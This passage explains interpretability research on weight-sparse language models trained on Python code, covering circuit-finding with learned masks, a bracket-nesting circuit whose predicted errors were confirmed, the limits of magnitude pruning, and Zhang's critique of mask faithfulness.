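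Training the switches together lets the search remove sets of nodes that would be kept if each node were scored separately. In the cancelling network, the loss is flat when all three inputs are on, so at first the penalty pushes all the switches down equally. If x₁ and x₂ turn off in the same step, the loss stays at zero, whereas a method using exact scores for single removals would keep both.

Gao and colleagues applied this search to 20 tasks in which a model chooses between two ways of continuing a piece of Python code. They compared a sparse model with an ordinary one that predicted code about equally well. At the same task loss, the sparse model's circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as the ordinary model's.

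One of the circuits, which determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two, also made some mistakes predictable. One part of the model detects opening brackets, another averages this signal over all the preceding text, and a third checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. If this reading is right, a very long nested list should dilute the average and make the model close it with only one bracket. Extra opening brackets in an earlier comment should raise the average and make the model close a flat list with two. Both predictions held, and the long lists caused errors in both the complete sparse model and similarly capable ordinary models. This is better evidence for the reading than a low loss on the original task, because the predictions concern inputs that weren't used to find the circuit.

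### What size and learned masks each contribute

Using magnitude is less risky here than in ordinary pruning because there is no finished network to misrepresent. If the cutoff removes a useful weight, the loss rises, and training has thousands more steps to build the computation from other connections. The cutoff can still influence which mechanism the model learns, but the surviving weights are the complete model, so none of its computation depends on the removed ones.

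However, a surviving weight may have nothing to do with the task under study. In the circuit that closes strings, the four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the task uses only 9 of them. In the bracket circuit, the main components have 283 connections. Magnitude shows that a connection was useful enough to keep in a model of Python code in general. Identifying the connections a particular task uses requires a second step that measures effects on that task. In Hamblin and colleagues' sparse AlexNet, magnitude also remained a poor guide to single features, even after training had encouraged sparsity.

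Gao and colleagues train the learned masks to give the right answers, but Zhang warns that this can reward a circuit for correcting the model's mistakes. Zhang therefore trained masks to reproduce the model's decisions, right or wrong. Switching off nodes can also cause the model's normalization layers to amplify the remaining ones, which lets a small circuit succeed in a way that the full model does not. When Zhang prevented this amplification, the circuits of the original and 70%-sparse models matched their models much better. Gao and colleagues accept that setting nodes to their averages is an imperfect test of whether a circuit is faithful.

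Their results also don't show that magnitude is the best criterion for training sparse models. The sixteenfold difference is between sparse and ordinary training, and another criterion might have produced equally small circuits. Zhang's results suggest that the important step is learning under the sparsity constraint, since removing weights from a finished model did not shrink its circuits. But the two experiments used different kinds of models, tasks and sparsities. Zhang proposes training the same vision transformer with sparse weights from the start, which would be a fairer comparison.

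Sparse training takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training to reach the same ability, so sparse models cannot replace the largest ordinary ones. Gao and colleagues therefore trained a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with layers that translate between the two models' internal values. They changed a value in the sparse model that represents the type of quotation mark, then translated that change into the ordinary model, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar experiment on when a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. These tests show that the two models share some features, but the ordinary model could still compute those features through different connections.
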